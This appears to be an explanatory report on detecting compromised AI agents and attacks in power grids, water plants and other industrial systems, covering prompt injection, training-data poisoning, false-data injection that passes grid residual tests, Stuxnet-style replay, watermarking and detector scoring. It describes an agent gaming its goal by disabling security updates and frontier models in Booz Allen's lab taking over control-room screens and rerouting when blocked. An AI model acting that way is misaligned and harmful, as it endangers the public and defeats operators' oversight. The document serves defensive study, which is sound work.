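# Detecting compromised AI agents in critical infrastructure and responding when a cooperating system has been subverted

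## What a compromised agent is and how detection is measured

Power grids, waterworks, railways, ports and ships rely on automated agents. An agent is software or a machine that takes in information, decides and acts without a person approving each step. It can be a small computer that opens a valve when a tank runs low, or a language model that reads a shipping document and books a lorry. A compromised agent is one whose inputs, instructions, credentials, code or model an attacker has altered, so that it no longer serves its operator. Most agents rely on the outputs of other agents or controllers, called cooperating systems, and an attacker who controls one of these can often misdirect the rest without attacking them directly.

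On a grid, protective relays trip breakers when they sense a fault, controllers raise or lower generation to match demand, and forecasting software estimates the next day's load. Logistics companies use software to order goods, check documents and assign cargo to vehicles. A ship's autopilot compares the position from its satellite receiver with the planned track and moves the rudder to correct any deviation. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes a railway control system that stops a train before it enters a flooded or occupied section of line.

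Attacks on such systems already do physical damage. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that in the six months to October 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing pressure loss and flooding, and took a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI.

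### The layers of an industrial system

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that measure and control physical processes. Its basic unit is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target value (the set point) and works out a command, and an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor carries it out. The loop repeats every few milliseconds in some processes and every few minutes in others. In many plants the controller is a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC). Operators watch and command many controllers from a control room using SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software. In one of NIST's examples, the control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new set points as needed. The operators of a large network therefore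 see most of it only through SCADA.

Engineers commonly describe industrial systems with the Purdue Model, which sorts equipment into numbered levels. Joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, places AI in those levels roughly as follows.

| Level | Equipment | Automation and AI found there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of the data on which models train |
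| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Fixed control logic; in some modern devices, small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance load |
| 2 | SCADA and operator screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems and data archives | Models that predict maintenance needs and advise operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents, sometimes working on data exported from the plant |

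Conventional automation still handles most control. Machine-learning models in levels 0 to 3 mostly predict and advise, and language models are used mostly in the office. For example, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning that gives control-room staff real-time recommendations.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) surveys proposals for language-model agents in power systems, vehicles and drones. These agents observe, reason, act and update their memory in a loop much like a controller's. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam et al., 2026) explains that such an agent can plan a grid study, call a conventional power-flow solver and write up the result, although these skills "have barely reached" engineering work that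 demands verified calculation. Suppliers want to go further. Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* reports an October 2026 plan for agents that recommend or initiate corrective actions in plants, while staff keep the critical decisions. An agent that initiates a correction is acting on the control layers, not just advising them.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much utilities use AI. New York's utilities use it for inspections, outage modelling and customer service, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), and the state's regulator has ordered them to report on that use twice a year. Connecticut's attorney general petitioned for a similar review because the extent of use there is not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

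### Five routes to compromise

The simplest way to compromise an agent is to falsify its inputs without changing the agent itself. If an attacker transmits counterfeit satellite signals that a ship's receiver accepts as genuine (spoofing), the autopilot will steer accurately along the wrong track.

Injected instructions also arrive through the inputs, but they work on agents built around a language model, which receives its instructions and the material it processes as one stream of text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from ASD's ACSC, gives the example of a phishing email whose wording causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for placing text in an agent's inputs that a language model treats as an instruction from its operator.

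An attacker who has stolen an agent's credentials doesn't need to influence the agent itself. Agents identify themselves to services and to one another with secret keys or tokens, so anyone with a copy can give commands in the agent's name. An organisation makes theft easier and more rewarding if it shares one key among several agents or never changes a key.

Altering code or a model requires deeper access. The consultancy Booz Allen had frontier AI models attempt this in an isolated laboratory copy of a manufacturing plant. Help Net Security reports that one model first edited the wrong version of the operator interface. When it saw no change on the displays, it went through the live sessions, found editable code in the exported project and pushed a full-screen takeover to the control room.

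The remaining way to compromise an agent is through its supplier, before the operator installs it. An attacker might add false records to the training data of a load-forecasting model so that it learns to underestimate demand in certain weather. The utility then receives the model it ordered with the flaw already in it.

### Faults, and agents that stray by themselves

Much of what looks like compromise is not caused by an attacker. Sensors stick, cables break, and machine-learning models drift, losing accuracy when the plant changes in ways their training data did not cover. Rojas and colleagues describe a fault specific to language models, which can write a fluent dispatch report whose numbers look plausible but exceed the limits of the lines or generators.

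An agent can also depart from its task while every component works as designed. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime, and which disables security updates because they cause reboots. This failure, in which an agent satisfies its goal as stated but defeats the goal's purpose, is known as specification gaming.

The symptoms may be identical in all these cases. Engineers watch the residual, the difference between what sensors report and what a model of the system predicts, and it can grow in the same way whether a pressure gauge has corroded or an intruder is rewriting its output. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Duplicate equipment works well against random faults, since two gauges seldom fail together. NIST cautions that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack. Someone who can falsify one gauge can often falsify the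 spare. Reinstalling clean software may remove an intruder, but it does not correct a badly specified goal.

### Three questions a detector can answer

A detector can check an agent's identity, software or behaviour. Keys, passwords and certificates are used to check identity. To check software, an operator can compare the installed code with an approved copy or use remote attestation, in which a machine sends another party cryptographic evidence of what software it is running. To check behaviour, an operator can use fixed rules about permitted actions and anomaly detectors, which are programs that raise an alarm when behaviour departs from a model of what is normal.

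Booz Allen's test shows that a valid identity is weak evidence that a system is uncompromised. A single SCADA gateway held live, authenticated sessions to fourteen devices, including every programmable controller that the attacking model had identified. Commands sent through the gateway would have reached the controllers from a source they accepted. The model also recognised that it could "make the operator screens lie", so staff might have seen nothing odd. Logs are of limited help too. In a hypothetical scenario from ASD's ACSC, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent, inherits the agent's wide permissions and approves payments. The audit trail looks legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action in it.

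Approved software can also misbehave. A navigation program given a false position will act on it, and a language model can follow an injected instruction without any change to the model itself. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the installed model will still match the approved copy, because both are poisoned.

Good behaviour also does not prove an agent's identity or show that its software is unaltered. Altered code can lie idle until a chosen date, and an impostor can pass on correct readings for weeks. In Booz Allen's laboratory, a model detected that a protective relay was sending the same unanswered network request every second, and worked out how to impersonate the partner the relay was calling. If the model had only sent the expected replies, a behavioural check would have found little wrong.

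The table sets the five routes against the three kinds of check, on the assumption that each check works as designed.

| Route | Identity check | Software check | Behaviour check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False inputs | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm possible if the detector has readings outside the attacker's control |
| Injected instructions | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm possible once the agent acts on them |
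| Stolen credentials | No alarm | No alarm from the genuine agent; alarm possible if the impostor's machine must also prove its software | Alarm possible if the impostor's commands are unusual |
| Altered code or model | No alarm | Alarm, if the check covers the altered part | Alarm possible once the change takes effect |
| Corrupted before delivery | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm possible once the flaw shows |

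An identity check is worth doing because it keeps out outsiders without a valid key, but it catches none of the five. Behavioural checks could catch any of them, but they also make the most mistakes.

### Detection rate, false alarms and time

The detection rate is the share of compromised cases in which a detector raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases in which it raises one. Time to detection is the interval between the start of the compromise and the alarm.

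Detection and false-alarm rates should be reported with the conditions under which they were measured. A detection rate is measured on a set of known attacks and may not hold for attacks the testers didn't anticipate. The number of false alarms depends on how often the detector judges each agent, as well as on the false-alarm rate. At a rate of 1% per judgment, a detector that judges once a day raises about one false alarm per healthy agent every hundred days, while one that judges every minute raises about 14 per healthy agent every day.

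Improving one of the three measures can also worsen another. A more sensitive threshold catches more attacks but flags more innocent behaviour. Waiting for further evidence can reduce both kinds of error, but it delays detection, and there may be little time. Help Net Security reports that one of Booz Allen's models needed little more than 16 minutes to get through the plant's outer defences and start work in the control zone. A detector that reviewed each agent once a day could have an excellent detection rate and still report such an intrusion hours too late.

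### Why most alarms can be false

When compromise is rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. If an attacker controls the agent on 1 in every 1,000 agent-days (one agent working for one day), then 100,000 agent-days include 100 compromised ones, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 normal agent-days, or 999. Of the 1,098 alarms in total, 99 are genuine, or about 9%.

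The same calculation in symbols is Bayes' theorem. With *p* for the share of compromised agent-days (the base rate), *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate,

P(compromised, given an alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.00999) ≈ 0.09.

A better detection rate barely helps. Raising *d* to 100% leaves the share of alarms that are genuine at about 9%, whereas cutting *f* from 1% to 0.1% raises it to about 50%. Axelsson made this point about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). His example is a small installation that each day produces a million audit records and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its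 alarms would be genuine.

Axelsson's base rate and the 1 in 1,000 used above are both assumptions, and few operators can know their own rate. The effect of false alarms on the people who answer them is less speculative. Axelsson drew on research into process and plant control, in settings such as power stations, paper mills and large ships, to argue that most operators would lose all faith in a detector by the time half its alarms were false. In the worked example, more than nine in ten alarms are false, and a utility with 200 agents would see about two false alarms every day and a genuine one every five days.

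### What a second check adds

A second detector makes alarms much more reliable if its errors are independent of the first one's. Before any alarm, the odds of compromise are 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies them by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 99, which gives 99 to 999, or about 1 to 10. If a second detector with the same rates but different evidence also raises an alarm, the odds grow by another factor of 99, to nearly 10 to 1, so about 91% of double alarms are genuine. In the count of 100,000 agent-days, the second detector confirms 98 of the 99 true alarms and repeats only about 10 of the 999 false ones. An operator who acts only on double alarms therefore misses one more compromise than with the first detector alone.

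The gain comes from requiring both detectors to fire. An operator who responds when either one fires will miss almost nothing, but will face nearly 2,000 false alarms, and only about 5% of all alarms will be genuine.

For two detectors to be independent, a false alarm from the first on a normal day must not make a false alarm from the second more likely. Buying them from different vendors is not enough. Two detectors that read the same pressure gauge don't meet this condition, because one bad gauge sets off both. If the second detector repeats every verdict of the first, its alarm multiplies the odds by 1, and the share of alarms that are genuine stays at 9%. Partial overlap also weakens the second alarm. About half of double alarms are genuine if the second detector repeats only one in ten of the first one's false alarms, and 16% are genuine if it repeats half of them.

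An attacker can also exploit shared inputs. If both detectors depend on one stream of readings, someone who falsifies that stream can keep both from raising an alarm, and the detection rate for that attack falls towards zero, however high it was in testing. The second check has to use a source the attacker would need to compromise separately, such as a gauge on another network. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training plant staff to validate AI output against alternative sensors, including the human senses.

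## False readings that pass the checks: power-grid measurements and Stuxnet

A large grid has many more meters than its operators strictly need, spread over many sites, and the laws of electricity relate their readings to one another. Power engineers have used this redundancy since the 1970s to find broken meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that this method can miss deliberate falsification of a few meters, because an attacker who knows the grid can choose false readings that agree with one another and with all the true ones.

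### State estimation and the residual test

Substation meters measure power flows and voltages, and SCADA carries the readings to the control centre. Software there estimates the grid's state, a small set of quantities from which it can calculate every flow. Operators use the estimate to judge, for instance, whether the grid could withstand losing a generator.

The full equations for alternating current are slow to solve and sometimes yield no solution, so engineers often use a linear approximation called the DC power-flow model. In this model, the state is a list of voltage angles, one for each bus (a junction where lines, generators or customers connect). The angle measures how far the bus's alternating voltage is ahead of or behind the voltage at a chosen reference bus. Power flows along a line from the bus that is ahead to the bus that is behind, and the flow equals the angle difference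 divided by the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current).

One equation then covers all the meters:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of *m* readings, *x* is the list of *n* unknown angles and *e* is the list of meter errors. The matrix *H* converts angles into the readings they would produce. It depends on which lines connect which buses and on the lines' electrical properties.

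With more readings than unknowns, no set of angles will match every reading exactly. The software picks the angles that come closest, by minimising the weighted sum of squared mismatches:

*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*

*W* weights each meter by the reciprocal of its error variance, so more accurate meters count for more. The residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, is the part of the readings that the estimate does not explain. The software raises an alarm if the residual's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a threshold τ. Engineers set τ from the false-alarm rate they will accept. If meter errors are normally distributed, the squared length, suitably scaled, follows a chi-square distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom, one for each surplus meter. Engineers can use that distribution to find the threshold that the residual's length would exceed, say, 1% of the time with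 untampered readings.

After an alarm, the simplest procedure is to discard the meter with the largest normalised residual and estimate again, repeating both steps until the test passes. Engineers later developed better methods for finding several bad meters whose errors interact. As Liu and colleagues point out, all these methods start from the same test, so none is used if the residual stays small.

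### A grid with three buses

Suppose three buses form a triangle, and each line has a reactance of 1 and one equally accurate meter. Bus 1 is the reference, with an angle of zero, so the three flows are P12 = −θ₂, P13 = −θ₃ and P23 = θ₂ − θ₃. The meters give one more reading than is needed to find the two unknown angles, so the readings can be checked against each other. The flow from bus 1 to bus 2 plus the flow from bus 2 to bus 3 must equal the flow from bus 1 to bus 3.

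| Case | Readings P12, P13, P23 | Best-fitting flows | Estimated θ₂, θ₃ | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All readings true | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.1, −0.2 | 0 |
| P13 raised | 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.133, 0.267, 0.133 | −0.133, −0.267 | 0.058 |
| P13 and P23 raised | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 | −0.1, −0.3 | 0 |

When the attacker raises P13 alone, the readings violate the condition by 0.1. Least squares spreads the mismatch evenly over the three meters, so each reading differs from its fitted value by about 0.033, and the length of the residual is √3 × 0.033, or about 0.058. If each meter has a standard error of 0.01, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is about 0.026, so the residual triggers the alarm.

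If the attacker also raises P23, the mismatch disappears, so falsifying more of the data leaves less evidence. If one unit is 100 megawatts, the control centre's estimate now has customers at bus 3 drawing 50 megawatts when they are drawing 30, and it includes 10 megawatts of generation at bus 2 that doesn't exist. A dispatcher could start a generator or disconnect customers to relieve an overload that exists only in the data.

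### Why the residual stays the same

The last row of the table is an instance of a general result. Let the attacker add a list of false amounts *a* to the readings, so that the control centre receives *z* + *a*. The estimate becomes

*x̂*′ = *x̂* + (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wa*

Now suppose the attacker has chosen *a* = *Hc*, where *c* is any list of errors in the angles. The added term becomes (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹(*H*ᵀ*WH*)*c*, which is just *c*. The estimate is therefore wrong by exactly *c*, and the new residual is

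(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

which is the old residual. In the three-bus grid, *c* = (0, −0.1) gives *a* = (0, 0.1, 0.1), the two increases in the last row.

The falsified readings produce the same residual, noise included, as the true readings would have. Tightening the threshold therefore doesn't help, because a stricter test would flag falsified readings exactly as often as true ones.

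### What the attacker must know and reach

The attacker needs to know *H*, which changes whenever a crew takes a line out for maintenance or a fault disconnects one. The current *H* is normally available only in control centres. The attacker also has to alter the right readings, either on their way to the estimation software or at the meters, many of which are in guarded substations.

An attacker may need to control only a few meters. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on standard test grids of 9 to 300 buses. In the largest, which has 1,122 meters, shifting one chosen angle by a chosen amount required controlling 10 meters in most cases and never more than 27, and an ordinary computer found the combination in under 1.4 seconds. An attacker who instead controlled a random tenth of the meters or fewer almost never had a combination that left the residual unchanged, but could still shift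 the estimate somewhat by keeping the extra residual within the test's margin for ordinary meter error. The possible shift was larger on large grids than on small ones.

These results all come from simulations using the DC model. That approximation is less accurate on a large real grid, so false data calculated from it may have less effect there. Experienced staff may also notice an estimate that makes no sense. Liu and colleagues concluded that these practical constraints were severe and that the attacks posed no immediate threat to grids. Their result mainly shows that passing the residual test does not prove the readings are true.

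### Protected meters and altered lines

Protecting a meter forces its entry in *a* to be zero, which limits the attacker's choice of *c*. If the operator of the three-bus grid protects the meters on P12 and P13, the attacker cannot change either angle without being detected, so no hidden attack remains. In general, the protected meters alone must be enough to determine every angle, which requires at least *n* of them, or about 300 of the 1,122 in the largest test grid.

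Protecting fewer meters still limits what an attacker can do. Suppose the operator adds a protected meter for the total power drawn at bus 3. The attack that raised P13 and P23 now leaves a residual of about 0.115, twice that of the attack on P13 alone. An attacker can still falsify all three line flows in a way that preserves the total at bus 3, but can no longer fake demand there. A utility that can't afford to protect every angle can at least protect the quantities that its most costly decisions depend on.

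Operators can also make the attacker's copy of *H* out of date by changing the reactance of some lines, if those lines have equipment for it. In the three-bus grid, if the operator halves the reactance of the line between buses 1 and 3, the old attack leaves a residual of 0.033, above the threshold of 0.026. A 20% increase leaves only 0.011, which ordinary meter error would usually mask. Changing the line between buses 1 and 2 doesn't help against this attack, because the false amounts are consistent with each other whatever that line's reactance is. The changes must therefore be large enough and on the right lines. Their drawback is that they move power onto other lines, and they stop working once the attacker learns the new settings.

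### Stuxnet and replayed readings

An attacker can avoid these calculations by reusing genuine readings. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, reprogrammed PLCs at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. It recorded readings from normal operation and played them back to the monitoring systems while it drove the centrifuges outside their safe range and damaged them. The worm also hid the code it had changed from engineers who used infected computers to inspect the controllers.

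Recorded readings pass a residual test because they came from the real plant and are consistent with its physics. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares this attack, called replay, to intruders recording a security camera's video and playing it back during a break-in. *Attack models and scenarios for networked control systems* classifies attackers by how much they know about the system, what data they can read and what they can disrupt, and illustrates several attacks on a laboratory process with four water tanks. By these criteria, a replay attacker must be able to read and replace the sensor data but needs little knowledge of the process.

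Checks on AI agents have a similar gap. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) applied residual tests to the messages that agents on a simulated grid sent one another, and the tests missed most messages that were out of date but consistent.

A replay works only while the plant is in a steady state, because the recorded readings will not reflect a change in the set point or demand.

### A random signal in the commands

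Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed exploiting that weakness by adding a small random signal, called a physical watermark, to each command. The defender then checks that the readings respond to it. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) develops countermeasures of this kind for attacks on a control system's sensors.

A single control loop is enough to show how it works. Let *y* be the reading, *u* the command and *w* a random disturbance, and let each reading follow from the last by

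*y*ₖ₊₁ = *gyₖ* + *uₖ* + *wₖ*

where *g* is a fixed number that describes the process. The detector knows *g* and the commands, so it can compute the residual *y*ₖ₊₁ − *gyₖ* − *uₖ*, which in normal operation equals the disturbance *wₖ*. During a replay without a watermark, the controller receives old readings and works out the same commands as it did when they were new. The residual then equals the old disturbance, which looks just like a fresh one.

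Now suppose the defender adds a random amount *dₖ*, called a watermark, to each command. In normal operation, the detector subtracts the known *dₖ* along with the rest of the command, so the residual is still *wₖ*. Replayed readings contain the response to an old watermark *d*′, not the current one. The residual becomes *w*′ + *d*′ − *dₖ*, and its variance rises from *V_w* to *V_w* + 2*V_d*, where *V_w* is the variance of the disturbance and *V_d* is the variance of the watermark.

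The watermark disturbs the process even when it is healthy. In this loop it raises the variance of the process by a fraction *V_d*/*V_w*, so a watermark with half the variance of the natural disturbance makes the process fluctuate about 22% more widely. With that watermark, a detector that uses only the size of the residuals can reach a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate after about 90 readings, or seven and a half minutes at one reading every five seconds. If the operator will tolerate only 2.5% more fluctuation, the same detector needs about 4,800 readings, which takes more than six and a half hours. Comparing each residual with the random amount just added cuts this to about 470 readings, or 40 minutes, but a centrifuge or turbine can suffer lasting damage in less time than that.

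The defender must also generate and check the watermark somewhere the attacker does not control. Stuxnet's malicious code was inside the controllers, so a watermark that those controllers added and checked themselves would have been worthless. Even a watermark sent from the control room would have passed through the controllers, where the malicious code could have read it.

### Attacks that no monitor can detect

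An attacker who knows how the process behaves and can change both commands and readings can hide an attack without using a recording. In the loop above, suppose *g* is 0.9 and the attacker adds 1 to every command on its way to the actuator. The true level rises above where it should be by 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and eventually almost 10. The attacker calculates these amounts and subtracts them from the readings, so the residual is still *wₖ* at every step, with or without a watermark. The attacker doesn't need to know the watermark's random signal, because the process still responds to it and the falsified readings still contain that response.

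Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out exactly when undetectable attacks exist in systems described by linear equations. An attack is undetectable if the plant could have produced the same outputs at every moment from some other starting state with no attack. A monitor that sees only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the two cases, whatever algorithm it uses.

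How often an attacker can achieve this depends on the monitor. A static monitor, such as the grid's residual test, examines each set of readings by itself. It can't detect any attack that changes only the physical state of the plant, because true readings from a disrupted plant are still consistent with one another. A dynamic monitor also uses a model of how the state changes over time, so false readings have to change in a physically possible way. In the three-bus grid, 20 megawatts of real new demand would slow the generators slightly. If their speed doesn't change, a dynamic monitor could raise an alarm when the residual test would not. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) notes that a dynamic detector can outperform a static one while using fewer measurements.

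For dynamic monitors, the exact condition is that some attack *u* can drive a motion *x* inside the plant that never appears in the outputs:

*Eẋ* = *Ax* + *Bu* and 0 = *Cx* + *Du*, at every moment

The matrices *E* and *A* describe how the state evolves, *B* and *D* describe which states and readings the attacker can influence, and *C* describes which readings the state produces. Control engineers use the term zero dynamics for motions of the state that don't show up in the readings. In a linear system, a hidden motion adds to whatever else is happening, so the readings stay as they were. Pasqualetti and colleagues used the condition for hidden motion to design an attack that destabilises a simulated power system with three generators, and another that steals water from a reservoir in a simulated municipal network.

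They also proved that adding a test signal, such as a watermark, does not remove any of these attacks. A watermark does expose replay, so replay is not the most dangerous attack a defender could face. The proof assumes an attacker who knows every parameter and the full state of the plant at all times. An active test can still succeed against a less informed attacker, so the proof is compatible with the advice of Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues. Their paper, *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, recommends active detection because passive detection can fail against attackers who know the model and reach some of the inputs and outputs.

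To isolate compromised components and keep the rest of a plant running, an operator has to identify them, which is harder than detecting an attack. Pasqualetti and colleagues showed that some group of *k* compromised components is impossible to identify if and only if an attacker controlling some group of up to 2*k* components could carry out an undetectable attack. A plant may therefore have enough sensors to detect an attack through any three components but not enough to tell which two an attacker has taken over.

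The theorem is useful in practice even though few real attackers are omniscient. An operator with a reasonable model of the plant can calculate which combinations of sensors and actuators would allow a hidden attack, then add a sensor that the attacker can't reach and whose readings would reveal the hidden motion. The theorem assumes measurements without noise, but those in real plants are noisy, which helps attackers because a small enough false signal can pass for noise.

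### Frontier models in Booz Allen's laboratory

Attacks of this quality used to require specialists who knew the plant. Booz Allen's tests suggest that AI models can now supply some of that expertise. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in all eight scenarios. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), Booz Allen published the preliminary findings on 6 October 2026 and used two frontier models, which it declined to name. The models received network boundaries and general directions, but no source code or technical documents. People approved each exploit and each action that could have a physical effect, so the tests don't show what the models would do unsupervised.

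In one scenario, a model located a robotic arm, gained administrator rights, mapped the arm's protective zones and limits of movement, and moved it within minutes. The full-screen takeover of the control-room displays is weak evidence of deception because a real operator would notice it at once, whereas Stuxnet's replay worked because nothing looked unusual. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the model inferred it could make the screens show false information, but that the test did not show falsified process readings deceiving a real operator.

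If an attacker alters only the operators' screens and not the measurements, the readings in the controllers remain true, and a residual test that takes its data directly from the controllers will still work. But if the test's alarm appears on the same screens, the operators may never see it. A separate alarm panel or a gauge on the equipment itself would avoid this problem.

Firewalls, network segmentation and endpoint protection delayed or blocked some of the models' actions, and one controller at first rejected a stop command. In one run, a local-control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. Help Net Security reports that the models often switched methods or found another route when blocked. They relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols. A plant that has replaced its default passwords and requires authentication for commands would be a harder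 target than the laboratory.

Attackers are already using AI for the early stages of this work. In May 2026 the industrial security company Dragos reported that an attacker who broke into several Mexican government organisations had used commercial AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to map their networks. The AI identified a water-sector management interface as a route towards the control systems. Help Net Security reports no evidence that the attacker reached them.

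## A water-treatment testbed: how well anomaly detectors find attacks

The checks on grid measurements rely on equations that describe the physical system. A waterworks with pumps, filters and chemical dosing is harder to describe that way, so researchers train programs on records of normal operation to learn how the readings relate to one another. They have tested many of these anomaly detectors on data from one small plant in Singapore. The published scores are high, but many depend on a scoring rule under which random alarms score as high as the best detectors.

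### The plant and the attacks

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a scaled-down, six-stage treatment plant that the iTrust research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design runs for security research. According to *ALGAN* (2023), its PLCs read 25 sensors, such as flow meters and tank-level gauges, and drive 26 actuators, such as pumps and motorised valves. The best-known dataset, from December 2015, contains one record per second for 11 days.

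The plant ran normally for seven days. Over the next four, researchers launched 36 attacks that affected it physically, each compromising one or more sensors or actuators. Some papers give a total of 41, but *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) left out five that had no physical effect on the plant.

About 12% of the records from those four days fall within an attack, according to *SRLR* (2025). *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports that one attack lasted 598 minutes and every other attack lasted less than 30. The longest attack therefore accounts for about two thirds of the total time under attack.

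### From normal data to an alarm

Most of these detectors either forecast the next readings or compress the current ones and try to rebuild them. *Scale-Robust and Global-Aware Representation Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the forecasting method. The model receives a short run of consecutive records and predicts the next one. Training uses only normal data and adjusts the model to bring its predictions as close as possible to the actual records. The assumption is that a model trained this way will predict normal operation well and attacks badly.

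Once running, the detector compares each new record with the model's prediction. Suppose all readings are scaled from 0 to 1, and the model predicts a tank level of 0.62 and a flow of 0.40. The plant reports 0.70 and 0.45, so the errors are 0.08 and 0.05. If the typical error in normal operation is 0.01 for the level and 0.05 for the flow, whose meter is noisier, the ratios of error to typical error are 8 and 1. Many detectors use the largest ratio, here 8, as the anomaly score and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

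*PhaseNet++* (2026) sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on validation data, so about 1% of similar normal data should exceed it. Many researchers instead report results at the threshold that works best on the test attacks. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues did this in *Position* (2024) to match earlier papers, although they disliked the practice. An operator can't choose a threshold this way, because it would require labelled records of future attacks.

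### High scores and one long attack

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged moments that belong to an attack. Recall is the detection rate, measured here as the share of attack moments that the detector flags, not the share of attacks it detects.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

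The neural network in *Anomaly Detection for Water Treatment System based on Neural Network* (2018) scored 0.812, where a perfect detector scores 1. It found 25 of 34 attacks, raised 7 false alarms, and on average detected an attack after 11% of it had passed. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) lists several detectors with scores between 0.81 and 0.89. Five models in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) scored between 0.926 and 0.975.

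A detector can get an F1 score of about 0.8 while missing 35 of the 36 attacks. If it flagged all of the 598-minute attack and nothing else, its precision would be 100% and its recall about 66%, for an F1 of 0.79. The 2018 paper warned that F1 overrates the detection of long attacks, and that a short attack can still be devastating.

### How point adjustment flatters a random detector

Many papers also apply a rule called point adjustment before they calculate F1. If the detector flags at least one moment of an attack, the rule counts every moment of that attack as detected. This is partly reasonable, since one alarm may be enough to make an operator investigate. But the rule counts one lucky alarm as hours of correct detection, while each false alarm still counts as a single moment.

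Suppose a test has 10,000 moments, of which 1,000 belong to one attack. One detector flags each moment at random with 1% probability, so it flags about 10 attacked moments and 90 normal ones. A much better detector flags 800 attacked moments and 100 normal ones.

| Detector | Attacked moments flagged | Normal moments flagged | Plain F1 | Point-adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 0.018 | 0.957 |
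| Skilled | 800 of 1,000 | 100 of 9,000 | 0.842 | 0.952 |

The random detector is almost certain to flag at least one moment of the attack, because the chance of missing all 1,000 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Point adjustment then raises its recall from 1% to 100% and its precision from 10% to 92%, which puts it slightly ahead of the skilled detector.

Siwon Kim and colleagues demonstrated the problem in theory and on standard datasets in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021). Sarfraz and colleagues later confirmed it on SWaT, where random guessing beat every published detector they tested.

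### Results under stricter scoring

Sarfraz and colleagues scored each detector with and without point adjustment. They also used a range-based F1, which gives a short attack as much weight as a long one. These are some of their results on SWaT:

| Detector | Point-adjusted F1 | Plain F1 | Range-based F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.217 |
| Anomaly Transformer (neural network) | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.331 |
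| MERLIN (searches for unusual stretches of data) | 0.934 | 0.217 | 0.286 |
| GDN (neural network) | 0.866 | 0.810 | 0.385 |
| PCA error | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.574 |

Principal component analysis (PCA), a decades-old statistical method, had the best plain and range-based scores in the comparison. It finds the combinations of readings that account for most of the normal variation, and the error is whatever those combinations can't reproduce. Its range-based score was still only 0.574, and the neural networks' scores fell by half or more when the long attack no longer got extra weight.

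Researchers continue to develop more elaborate neural networks. Lee and colleagues' detector, STAGER, had the best average rank of ten methods on three datasets. That rank doesn't show how much better STAGER did than the other methods or how many attacks it missed.

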